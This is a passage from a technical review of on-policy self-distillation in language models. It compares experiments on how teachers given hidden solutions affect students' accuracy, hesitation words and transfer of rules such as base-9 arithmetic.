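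The two top-1 targets are also similar. Across ten models, Li, Xue and colleagues found that the student and a teacher with a full solution ranked the same token first at 93.3% of positions. At those positions, the two targets differ only in weight, and both make the student more certain of the token it was already most likely to write. That may reduce accuracy whether or not the teacher has hidden information. If the rate was similar in Yang and colleagues' runs, the two targets were different tokens at only about 7% of positions.

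### Full distributions and sampled tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested whether OPSD needs the teacher's full distribution. They trained Qwen3-4B on answers of up to 2,048 tokens, once with the full distribution and once with only the teacher's scores for the tokens the student sampled. They measured pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Target | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
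|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 84.1% | 60.0% |
| Student's sampled token | 82.1% | 57.3% |

Each of these mathematics contests has 30 questions, so the differences amount to less than one question per contest.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The method needs no reference solutions. Instead, the model answers each question eight times, and the majority answer is presumed correct. The teacher then sees one of the answers that agree with the majority, and the student trains on answers that disagree. Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode averaged 57.1% over five mathematics benchmarks when trained with the full distribution and 43.5% when trained with sampled tokens, compared with 43.6% before training.

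In both papers, however, the two versions differ in divergence as well as width. The full-distribution version uses forward KL, while the sampled-token version estimates the gradient of reverse KL. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried two other divergences over the full vocabulary. With reverse KL, training collapsed, and the average answer grew from 2,700 characters at step 25 to 99,000 at step 125, mostly through repetition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with a mixture of the two, gave an average of 43.3%. With either of these divergences, a full-vocabulary target did no better than a single sampled token, so the difference attributed to width may come from the divergence instead.

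The best divergence also depends on the model. Li, Xue and colleagues trained several models for 100 steps with full-vocabulary targets and averaged their accuracy over four contests. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell 4.4 points with forward KL and 30.3 with reverse KL, while OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's rose 1.3 points with forward KL and 3.0 with reverse KL. Either cause could explain the small advantage Zhao and colleagues found for the full distribution.

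Hübotter and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of three versions, using Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems with three random seeds. All three use the same teacher, which sees feedback on the student's attempt, and use its log-ratios to decide which tokens to encourage. The widest version covers the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position, and a narrower one covers only the most likely token. The narrowest averages the log-ratios of the tokens in the answer and applies that average to the whole answer.

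Accuracy fell with each reduction in the target's width, starting from 48.8% for the full method. But even the version with one number per answer did better than reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, which reached 41.2%, so both narrower versions presumably scored between those figures. Some of the benefit of hidden information evidently remains when very little of it can pass through the target.

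Their version with only the student's most likely token has the same width as the student's top-1 target in Yang and colleagues' work, but it trains the student differently. The log-ratio is negative when the teacher assigns the token a lower probability than the student does, so training can lower the token's probability, whereas Yang and colleagues' target can only raise it.

### How many tokens to keep

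Li, Wang and colleagues also trained on the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, for four values of $k$. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Tokens kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 56.9% |
| 50 | 55.9% |
| 100 | 59.0% |
| 200 | 58.1% |
| Full vocabulary | 57.1% |

Accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with $k$, and the differences are probably mostly noise. Three of the benchmarks are contests with 30 questions each, where one more correct answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, so the range from 55.9% to 59.0% equals about five questions. The paper's main comparison also gives 54.3% for the full-vocabulary method on this model, so chance or other settings can change the result by about as much as $k$ does. The table does suggest that 20 tokens are enough for most of the gain in accuracy. The experiment did not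 test whether 20 tokens transmit less about a particular $r$.

How a method chooses its tokens may matter more than how many it chooses. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, using ordinary distillation, where the teacher has no hidden information. They trained students with 300 million parameters from scratch, using a teacher with 3 billion. Some students matched the teacher's most likely tokens, and others matched tokens drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Calibration error is the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

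| Target | Language-modelling loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Teacher's top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| About 12 different tokens sampled from the teacher | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Training without a teacher gave a loss of 2.81, so the top-3 and top-12 targets were worse than no distillation. Training on 12 sampled tokens worked as well as training on the full distribution. The top-12 targets did worse because their gradient pointed 58 degrees away from the full-distribution gradient and was 2.4 times as long. The gradient from 12 sampled tokens was only 4 degrees off and the same length. Keeping only the top tokens systematically exaggerates their probabilities, whereas the errors from random sampling average out.

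Targets with the same number of tokens can have very different effects, so that number is a poor predictor of leakage. A target made up only of the teacher's most probable tokens can harm a student even when there is no hidden information to leak, so the rapid loss of accuracy with the teacher's top-1 token in Yang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that leakage caused it.

### How many positions to train on

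The amount a student receives also depends on how many positions in the text have a target. Li, Xue and colleagues tested applying the loss only where the teacher ranks the student's sampled token among its 4 or 16 most likely. They label these tests top-4 and top-16, but the numbers refer to this rank, not to the width of the target. In a separate test, they limited the number of vocabulary entries in the loss. Neither change improved accuracy consistently across models.

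They also selected positions by the student's uncertainty. On Qwen3-1.7B, with answers of up to 256 tokens, OPSD on every position raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.1%. Training only on the fifth of positions where the student was most uncertain gave 36.9%, and training only on the most certain fifth gave 37.6%. On this model, training on a fifth of the targets kept most of the gain. The remaining targets may still reveal a lot about $r$, since a few can be enough to identify a solution.

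Accuracy also depends on where in the answer the training positions lie. When Li, Xue and colleagues trained on 256 positions, the first 256 gave the best accuracy and the last 256 gave the worst. They found that the teacher's and student's predictions become more similar later in an answer, probably because the text so far already determines much of what follows. If so, most of the dependence on $r$ lies near the start, and a method could drop many of the later targets while keeping most of that dependence.

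### What a decisive comparison would measure

None of the accuracy comparisons above includes a measure of leakage, and leakage cannot be inferred from accuracy. A student can become more accurate by learning methods that all the solutions share, or less accurate by learning a harmful habit that they share, without retaining anything about a particular solution.

A better experiment would use one frozen teacher and one divergence for every target, with several random seeds. It would also add a fourth target to Yang and colleagues' three: a single token sampled from the teacher. A sampled token has the same width as the teacher's top-1 token, but under forward KL its average gradient equals that of the full distribution. The sampled token should leak much less than the full distribution if width controls leakage, but about as much, apart from the extra noise of sampling, if leakage follows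 the average gradient.

For each target, the teacher's prompt should contain the right solution in one run, a solution to a different question in another and no solution in a third. Both kinds of solution should have the same heading. If remarks about a reference become just as common with unrelated solutions as with right ones, they come from the prompt rather than the content of the right solution. Researchers could also check whether the claims that students attribute to the reference are correct, such as the nine values in Yang and colleagues' example. Students that had learned something about the actual solutions would be right more often than students trained with unrelated ones.

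Students should be compared on remarks and accuracy after they have changed by equal amounts, for instance at equal KL divergence from the starting model. After 100 steps, a student trained on the teacher's top-1 token may have changed more than the others, so its higher count of remarks may only reflect a later stage of the same process.

Measuring retained information requires the test described earlier, in which a researcher guesses which of two solutions the teacher saw. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 200 questions are enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from chance, but a 52% success rate requires about 4,900. Some runs should use each question once and others ten times, to test the effect of repetition.

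## What students pick up from a teacher that already knows the answer

Yang and colleagues' students mention a solution they never saw. Students in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) also wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although they received only the question. Several groups have measured a less obvious change in these students, who hesitate less and check their work less.

### Why "wait" becomes less likely

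Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answer questions from a 2025 mathematics contest. They used the log-ratio described earlier to compare each token's probability with and without a verified solution in the prompt. "Given", "Assign", "succeeds" and "holds" scored high, since they follow easily once a solution is laid out. "Let", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "Maybe" scored far below zero. A few tokens reached −20 nats, which means the solution made them about 500 million times less likely.

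This evidence comes from one figure for one model, and the figure does not give averages for each word. The teacher's prompt also included a line stating whether the student's answer was correct, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the solution.

The usual explanation for why a teacher with the answer in its prompt makes "Wait" less likely is that it has nothing left to search for. This accounts for steps the student got right, but after a mistake the solution should make "Wait" more likely. Suppose a model writes "Wait" 40% of the time when the solution shows that the last step was wrong, and 4% of the time when it shows that the step was right. If both cases are equally likely without the solution, the model writes "Wait" 22% of the time. The score for "Wait", which is the log2 ratio of its probability with the solution to its probability without it, is then −2.46 bits when the solution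 confirms the step and +0.86 bits when it contradicts it. If half the steps are wrong, the teacher's average probability for "Wait" is still 22%, so the student learns to write it as often as before.

An overall drop in checking must therefore have another cause. The student may check more often than its error rate justifies, so checking less would be an improvement. Or a solution in the prompt may make the model write in the style of a finished result, even when the student's last step contradicts that solution.

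### Thinking models lose accuracy on long answers

The clearest harm appears in thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning, with checks and restarts, before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models with OPSD on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of that model with the full solution in its prompt, and training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. They then tested the models on three contests of 30 questions each, with 16 answers per question and up to 38,912 tokens per answer.

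| Model | Accuracy before | After OPSD (mean of three runs) | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 31.3% | −8.4 to −3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.6% | −8.1 to −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −8.4 to −3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.1% | −6.4 to −1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 59.8% | −3.1 to +0.2 |

All 15 runs ended below the starting model, although the interval for OLMo includes zero. The paper's headline figure, a relative drop of up to 17%, comes from a single run in which Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

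To separate the effect of the solution from that of distillation, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when this teacher was given only the question, and fell to 35.0% when it was also given the solution. Both runs had the same limit on training answers, so the limit alone can't explain the drop.

The damage grew with the amount of hidden information. When the teacher had only the final answer, students stayed close to their starting accuracy, even on long answers. When it had full solutions, the effect depended on how long the students' answers could be. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, students did as well as the starting model or better. With limits of about 32,000 tokens or more, they did as well or worse, and at the longest limit their answers were about 20% shorter. This is likely because checking may use up a short limit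 before the answer is finished, while a long limit leaves room for the checks to help.

The teacher did not have this problem when it wrote answers itself with the solution in its prompt. Its answers were much shorter, but it solved at least as many problems. The students picked up the short answers more reliably than the accuracy. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of hidden information on agent tasks and similarly found that how much the information helps the teacher does not reliably predict how much the student will gain.

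Kaur and colleagues also scored the same student text with both versions of the Qwen3-8B teacher. The uninformed teacher gave words of reconsideration a higher probability than the student did, while the informed teacher gave them a lower one. In an answer that ended up wrong, the informed teacher made "But" about 7 times less likely than the student did, and the "wait" after it about 144 times less likely. In an answer that ended up right, it made one "but" over 300,000 times less likely. These scores come from three short excerpts, so they don't establish how often the reversal happens. But the lower probabilities in the wrong answer are hard to explain by saying that no check was needed.

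After OPSD, the five models used fewer backtracking and verification words, mostly because they wrote less. Backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell from 124 to 101 per answer, but only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. Verification words such as "check" fell more, from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. The larger teacher had a stronger effect on "wait", which fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens when that teacher was given the solution, but only to 3.79 when it wasn't.

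### Reversing the signal

If the teacher's scores penalise useful hesitation, training in the opposite direction should encourage it. Shen and colleagues tested this with Anti-Self-Distillation (AntiSD), which combines a reversed score with reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward. A token whose log-ratio is $u$, in nats, receives an extra reward of

$$-\lambda\,\varphi(u), \qquad \varphi(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1 + e^{u}) - \ln 2\big]$$

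with $\lambda = 0.5$. This pushes the student away from the teacher, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Before the factor $\lambda$, a token with $u = -20$ receives 0.35, which is the maximum, and a token with $u = 5$ receives −2.16. The bonus for hesitation therefore has a ceiling, but the penalty for tokens that the solution implies has none. The method also switches the extra reward off when the teacher's entropy falls below 93% of its early value. Without this switch, training collapsed on two Qwen models near step 90.

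The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. "Self-distillation" here means the same reinforcement learning with the ordinary, unreversed score added.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | With self-distillation | With AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
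| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

On all five models, the reversed score helped and the ordinary score hurt. But some of the largest gains may come from a thinking mode the model already had. On three contests, Shen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B rose from 19.2% to 68.7% with AntiSD. On the same contests, Kaur and colleagues measured 63.5% for the model in thinking mode with no extra training. The test settings differ, but the low starting score suggests that Shen and colleagues began in non-thinking mode, and that much of the improvement came from the model starting to think at length.

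*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) tested the reversed signal without the pass/fail reward. Qwen3-4B, starting in non-thinking mode, began to write reasoning traces, and its accuracy rose sharply but never exceeded that of the same model with thinking mode on. Its answers then grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has no thinking mode, went from 63.8% accuracy at the start to 64.2% after 20 steps. By step 29, every answer hit the length limit and accuracy was zero.

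So the reversed signal by itself mainly makes a model write more. In AntiSD, the pass/fail reward can select the longer answers that pass. Combining the two does seem to help, because AntiSD raised this same instruct model's accuracy well above what the reward achieved alone, and a change of mode can't explain the gain.

### Confidence without the answer

Baumann and colleagues also put an incorrect solution in the teacher's prompt. Training away from this teacher again made answers grow until they hit the length limit. The instruct model's accuracy rose briefly only when the solution was incorrect. But answer length changed in much the same way in both cases, so this change can't depend on learning the right answer.

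A student can therefore pick up the confidence of someone who knows the answer without learning any answers. As in the earlier example with "Wait" and "So", the shift is present in the average teacher, so it can reach the student even when the mutual information gap is zero. In Feng and colleagues' random-bit case, the gap was at its maximum and the student learned nothing.

Kaur and colleagues found that the student of the informed larger teacher wrote fewer words of doubt than the student of the uninformed one, but its answers varied more. Over 16 attempts at a question, it gave 6.7 different final answers on average, compared with 6.0 for the other student. The two students solved almost the same number of questions at least once, 61 and 62 out of 90, so the informed teacher made each attempt less reliable without clearly reducing what the student could solve.

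Kim and colleagues attribute the decline in mathematics to this loss of expressed doubt, and warn that the loss may also lead models to give wrong answers confidently. Kaur and colleagues summarize that work as showing that shorter, more confident reasoning can help on a narrow set of familiar problems but hurts on unfamiliar ones.

A teacher can cause similar harm without being given the answer. Kaur and colleagues gave a Qwen3-8B teacher only the question and an instruction to be concise. The student's long answers became shorter and less accurate than the starting model's, although its accuracy improved under short length limits. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. On a 30-question contest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell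 from 15 correct answers (50.0%) to 9 (30.0%), and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 5 (16.7%) to 1 (3.3%).

The form of the hidden solution also affects how much a student reasons. Baumann and colleagues trained a thinking model both towards a teacher with a correct solution and away from one with an incorrect solution. The student's reasoning grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800 when both solutions included the reasoning that led to them, but shrank to about 1,200 when neither did.

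### A preference for the reference's route

Other effects do depend on the particular solution. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that prefer the solution they were given. According to Baumann and colleagues, the study found that giving the teacher less specific information, such as hints or general skills, reduces this bias but also weakens the learning signal.

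Such a preference can conflict with correctness. In the example with two solutions, a teacher that has the algebraic one gives a low score to a correct geometric answer, and may give a higher score to an algebraic answer that contains a mistake. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* tested for this by comparing a teacher's average log-ratio on right and wrong answers to the same question. When the teacher had a complete reasoning trace, it scored right answers higher than wrong ones if the answers were short and direct, but lower if they were long thinking-mode answers. Its scores were therefore a poor guide to correctness on the long answers, though this doesn't prove that it was following the reference's route.

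These preferences cancel in the average teacher if solutions of different kinds are equally common, but otherwise the student can learn to favour the more common route. Suppose a student starts with algebra 80% of the time, and $r$ is a random choice from its own successful attempts, of which 80% are algebraic. As in the earlier model of a moving teacher, let each solution multiply the odds of its own route by 9. The teacher then starts with algebra 97% of the time when shown an algebraic solution and 31% of the time when shown a geometric one. Averaged over $r$, this is 84%, so the common route becomes more common even though it works no better. With reverse KL, the student would move to 94%.

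Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the teacher a correct answer drawn from the student's own attempts. On Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A student can lose rare strategies in this way without memorizing which solution went with which question.

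### Whether the missing words cause the harm

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* provides the main evidence against blaming lost accuracy on the loss of "wait" and similar words. It trained Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B on either short, direct answers or long thinking-mode answers that the students wrote themselves, with the same teachers and references for both, and tested all students in thinking mode. By step 50, students trained on short answers had gained accuracy, while those trained on long answers had lost it. Yet for the Qwen model, the teacher lowered the average probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in both kinds of text. It did so with all six kinds of reference, from a bare answer to a full reasoning trace that contained phrases like "Wait, let me double-check".

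The same suppression therefore occurred with opposite outcomes, so its presence alone can't predict whether a student will get worse. The amount of suppression might still matter, and so might the number of points where a check would be useful, since a long answer has more of them.

The study also removed or reduced the loss at positions where the student had written one of these words. Across four runs, this changed the students' use of the words by −0.3% to +1.1% compared with normal training. Accuracy was 0.65 to 0.78 points lower, which is within the margin of error. If students stopped using these words because of the penalty on them, lifting it should have had a larger effect.

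But this test is weaker than it looks. Each version was run only once, and all four used short, direct answers, where there was no loss of accuracy to repair. A full-vocabulary loss also adjusts the logit for "wait" wherever the student could have written it. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2 at a given kind of position, leaving out the positions where it wrote the word still keeps about four in five of them in the loss.

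The loss also has the usual cap of 0.05, which can make training raise a word's probability even when the teacher gives that word a lower probability than the student does. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.2 and "So" 0.8, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Without the cap, the gradient for the logit of "Wait" is +0.15, so training makes the word less likely. With the cap, the term for "So" becomes a constant and the gradient is −0.04, so training makes "Wait" slightly more likely.

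Kaur and colleagues' own results also suggest that these words account for only part of the effect. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with the uninformed larger teacher and applied the loss only at words such as "wait" and "hmm", the student reached 38.5%. Applying it to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens gave 38.6%, and applying it to every token gave 39.2%. They suggest that reasoning can also branch at ordinary mathematical or connecting words, and they leave open whether losing these branches causes the drop in accuracy. A more direct test would use long thinking-mode answers and set the teacher's probability for words of hesitation equal to the student's at every position.

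## Whether the content of the hidden information is learned

A student can stop checking its work, or start mentioning a "reference solution", without learning the content of any particular solution. To test whether the student also learns the content, several groups changed or removed the hidden information and kept the rest of the training the same. On ordinary mathematics problems, this usually made little difference. But two experiments with rules that the student did not already follow show that it learned specific content.

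### What each control changes

Distillation can improve a student even when the teacher sees nothing extra, so comparing a trained student with the starting model can't show whether the student learned the content of the hidden information. Researchers use four controls to separate the effect of that content from the effect of distillation itself.

| What the teacher sees | What stays the same | What a difference in results reflects |
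|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Teacher's weights and thinking mode | Everything the reference adds, including its heading and length |
| The question and a wrong answer | Heading, format and length | Whether the answer is right |
| The question and another problem's solution | Heading and kind of text | Whether the solution fits the question |
| The question and the right answer, with more or less reasoning | The answer | What the reasoning adds |

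The question-only control works only if the teacher and student differ in some other way, because otherwise the loss would start at zero. In these experiments that difference is usually the thinking mode. The student writes short, direct answers with thinking off, and the teacher scores them with thinking on. The student can learn from this to reason more like a thinking model. Both modes use the same weights, so its accuracy with thinking on can also rise.

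### One answer in six forms

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* introduces a set of 5,319 mathematics problems for such comparisons. Each problem has six versions of the reference, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens), and all six end with the same answer. Qwen3-1.7B trained on 1,536 of these problems and wrote direct answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

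The table shows each student's gain over the starting model in percentage points, with thinking on. The first test used 384 new problems, on which the starting model scored 80.2%. The second used three contests of 30 problems each. Each figure is an average over one to four training runs.

| What the teacher sees besides the question | Tokens | Gain on new problems, step 100 | Gain on contests, step 50 |
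|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| The right answer | 13 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 | 4.35 |
| A list of key steps | 284 | 2.80 | 3.61 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 | 3.61 |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

A teacher that saw only the question produced more than half of the largest gain on new problems, and a teacher with another problem's answer did about as well. Longer references did not bring steadily larger gains. The full trace, nine times as long as the polished solution, helped less in both tests.

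The polished solution gives the best evidence that content helps this model. It beat the question-only control by 1.30 points on the new problems (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). But with six versions compared against one control, one can easily look better by chance, and this advantage is not statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons. On the contests, no version was clearly better than the control.

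The gains were largest on problems that the starting model had failed in all four direct attempts. With thinking on, that model already solved these problems 62% of the time, so training probably made an existing ability more reliable. The polished solution also added the most on these problems, raising accuracy by 7.03 points, compared with 3.97 for the question alone.

The reference has a clearer effect on SmolLM3-3B. After 50 steps, students whose teacher saw full traces had gained 2.58 points, compared with 0.59 for the question-only control, a difference of 2.0 points (interval 0.82 to 3.17). By step 100 both groups scored below the starting model, the full-trace students by 2.19 points and the control students by 5.25.

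The ranking also depends on how the students are tested. With thinking off, the question-only Qwen students beat the full-trace students by 10.81 points at step 100 by writing longer answers. With grading limited to the first 4,096 tokens, the question-only students came out 3.99 points behind. A gap in scores may therefore reflect how long the students write rather than what they learned.

It seems to matter whether the reference fits the question. The study replaced the polished solution with one of similar length from a different problem, and in another run did the same with the list of key steps. In both cases, accuracy was about two points lower than with the right reference. With the unrelated polished solution, the student gained 1.63 points over the starting model, close to the 1.80 it gained with no reference. These were single runs, but they suggest that a solution can help a little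 only if it is relevant to the problem.

The study also cut the full trace down to its opening, which removed the answer and most of the reasoning. Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points, within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that the removed content was useless, because the full trace had added only about 0.6 points.

### Other experiments without a reference

Li, Xue and colleagues ran the question-only control on three Qwen3 models, again with a thinking teacher and a student that trained with thinking off. Average accuracy over four contests, tested with thinking on, rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had solutions and to 55.4% when it had only the question. They attribute the gain mainly to the difference in thinking mode. In a separate test on five models, with teacher and student in the same mode, they gave the teacher an unrelated problem and its solution. They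 note that this swap also changes the prompt's length and the question's position, so it cannot isolate the effect of the solution's meaning. They conclude that the teacher's signal depends on its whole prompt and on whether its thinking mode matches the student's.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) turned thinking on or off separately for the teacher, for the student during training, and for the student at test time. OPSD gave no lasting gain when all three settings were the same. The largest gains came when thinking was on for the teacher and off for the student in both training and testing.

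In that setting, students did worse when their teacher saw the solution as well as the question. They scored 15.21 points lower on the 4B model and 8.60 points lower on the 8B model. On the 1.7B model the difference was 1.36 points, within the margin of error. A likely reason is that the solution suppresses the deliberation that these students would otherwise pick up from a thinking teacher. When students were tested with thinking on, the differences were small and went in both directions.

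Qiu and Agarwal also cite Shrestha and Tessier (2026), *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, as evidence that the gains can survive when researchers replace or remove the solution. Li, Xue and colleagues similarly conclude from that work that apparent gains may come from reasoning the starting model could already do.

### Why a capable teacher may teach little

The teacher does use the solution, despite the lack of benefit. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3-8B on 35 problems that it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. In new attempts, it solved none of them with only the question, but succeeded 1.4% of the time with another problem's solution and 58.6% with the right one. They also had it continue student answers that already contained a mistake. It reached a valid solution 63.0% of the time with the question alone, 53.5% with an unrelated solution and 88.5% with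 the right one.

But the teacher was poor at finding mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed it partial answers and asked whether each was correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged between 13.0% and 25.5% of those that contained an error, depending on the model's size. Evidently it can return to correct reasoning by following the solution, without recognising where the student went wrong.

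OPSD relies on the teacher's preferences between tokens, so Qiu and Agarwal tested those as well. They took student answers that contained an error and chose between possible continuations, using either the student's preferences or the informed teacher's. The teacher's choices raised the later success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% on the 1.7B model but made no clear difference on the two larger ones. Much of the solution's benefit to the teacher is therefore missing from the signal the student trains on.

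### Arithmetic in base 9

Transferred content is hard to detect with mathematics solutions, because the student has already learned most of the methods in them. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, used a rule that contradicts what the model had learned. They rewrote arithmetic and algebra problems in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written as 13. Only the solutions in the teacher's prompt show which base is used. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.4% of the ordinary versions but only 13.5% of the rewritten ones.

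They removed the problems they could identify as having the same answer in base 9 and base 10, and they tested students on new problems, so a large rise in accuracy means the student has learned the rule. To trace the rule more directly, they collected the calculations in each answer that are correct in only one of the two bases. For example, 12 − 4 = 7 is correct only in base 9, and 12 − 4 = 8 only in base 10.

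The table gives the share of these calculations that were in base 9. After each training step, the teacher's weights moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the student's.

| Fraction moved per step | Teacher sees full solution | Teacher sees only the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher, for comparison | 18% | 0% |
| 0 (frozen) | 7% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 97% | 3% |
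| 0.25 | 100% | 3% |

The frozen teacher was a weak example to copy because it mostly calculated in base 10, even with a base-9 solution in its prompt. A teacher that is regularly updated to the student's weights can do better. For example, if a solution in the prompt multiplies the odds of calculating in base 9 by 10, and the student starts at a probability of 2%, the teacher starts at 17%. If the student then reaches 17% and the teacher takes on its weights, the teacher rises to 67%, and after another round to 95%.

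When the teacher saw only the final answer, there was nothing for training to build up, because the teacher never calculated in base 9. The answer was written in base 9, which was a clue to the rule, but the teacher did not work the rule out. Zuin and colleagues had a similar problem with Gemma-4-12B, which often questioned the arithmetic in the solutions. Accuracy rose by at most 16 points until they told the teacher that the solution was correct and not to fix it.

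In the runs in the table, the teacher wrote the text, so the student saw base-9 calculations in the text as well as in the teacher's probabilities. But the student also learns the rule when it writes the text itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best settings raised accuracy by 31 to 34 points with student-written text, compared with 49 to 51 points with teacher-written text.

The student could learn the rule without becoming more accurate. At a fraction of 0.25, it did all of the traced calculations in base 9, yet Zuin and colleagues report that its accuracy was no higher than before training. A teacher that followed the student this quickly did enough damage to cancel the benefit of learning the rule.

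### Missing physics formulas

*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a student can learn a formula that only its teacher sees. The problems involve conditions in which a familiar formula fails. For example, a linear formula for the warming effect of carbon dioxide works for small increases, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

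Qwen3-8B had failed all of its 1,280 attempts on each of 14 such phenomena. The main test used the seven on which it succeeded at least half the time once the prompt stated the right formula. The student saw only the problem and wrote a short program to solve it. A frozen copy of the model, whose prompt had one extra sentence stating the formula, scored the program token by token. The loss combined this distillation with reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward.

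| What the teacher sees | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The problem and the right formula | 70.7% |
| Only the problem | 0.0% |
| The problem and another phenomenon's formula | 0.0% |

Ran and colleagues preregistered the comparison and required a difference of at least 30 points from each control. The comparison is the most direct evidence that content can pass through OPSD, because the student wrote all the text and the three versions differed only in the teacher's prompt. But the sample is small. The 70.7% figure has an interval of 40.0% to 95.4%, both runs with the right formula learned the same five phenomena, and each control had only one run.

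The reward also contributed to the result. Reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce while every attempt fails, but once distillation has produced a few correct programs, the reward can make them more common. So the formula was necessary, but distillation alone might have given a lower figure.

Accuracy on these seven phenomena was already zero, so the wrong formula could not lower it. Across all 70 phenomena in the training study, students whose teacher had the wrong formula scored 35.2 points lower than those whose teacher had the right one. That difference combines the loss of the right formula's help with any harm from the wrong formula.

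The test problems had new numbers but came from the same templates as the training problems. On separately written problems in which a standard method fails, the distilled students stayed below 10%. The experiment therefore shows that students can learn a formula for a familiar type of problem, but it gives no evidence that they get better at noticing when other formulas fail.

In another experiment, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned the student directly on the formula, training it to answer questions with the one-sentence statement, and then applied reinforcement learning. This had no clear benefit: accuracy changed by 6.5 points, with an interval of −9.0 to 20.0. A sentence of the same kind worked in the teacher's prompt, probably because the teacher had to apply it. The student could then learn from the teacher's probabilities which token to write next in an actual calculation.

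### Rules and facts

The base-9 convention applies to every question in its training set, and each physics formula applies to every problem of its type, whereas a final answer such as 102 applies to one question. This difference explains most of the contrast between the two groups of experiments.

A rule pushes the student in the same direction each time it comes up, while facts about separate questions push it in unrelated directions. A hundred pushes of size 1 add up to 100 if they share a direction, but typically to about 10 if their directions are random. A student may still memorise single facts, but tests on new questions would not reveal it.

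The rule, like the fixed instructions in context distillation, does not vary for a given question, so it adds nothing to the mutual information gap. The gap therefore leaves out the content that researchers have traced most clearly into students.

A rule also has to be new to the student. Worked solutions in ordinary mathematics contain many general methods, but a model that solves 80% of the problems can already use most of these methods. This is probably why six very different versions of a solution had similar effects.

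The two groups of experiments also differ in other ways, such as the loss and the room for improvement, so comparing them cannot prove the point. The base-9 experiment offers a closer comparison because the problems were the same and the training was otherwise alike, whether the teacher was given full solutions or final answers. Only the solutions, which showed the rule in use, changed how the student calculated. Even so, solutions and answers differ in length and in how well the teacher could use them.

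Information about one question can also help a student learn something general. The teacher needs the right formula or solution to give correct feedback on an attempt, and the student keeps what the feedback on many attempts has in common.

### Predicting which hidden information will transfer

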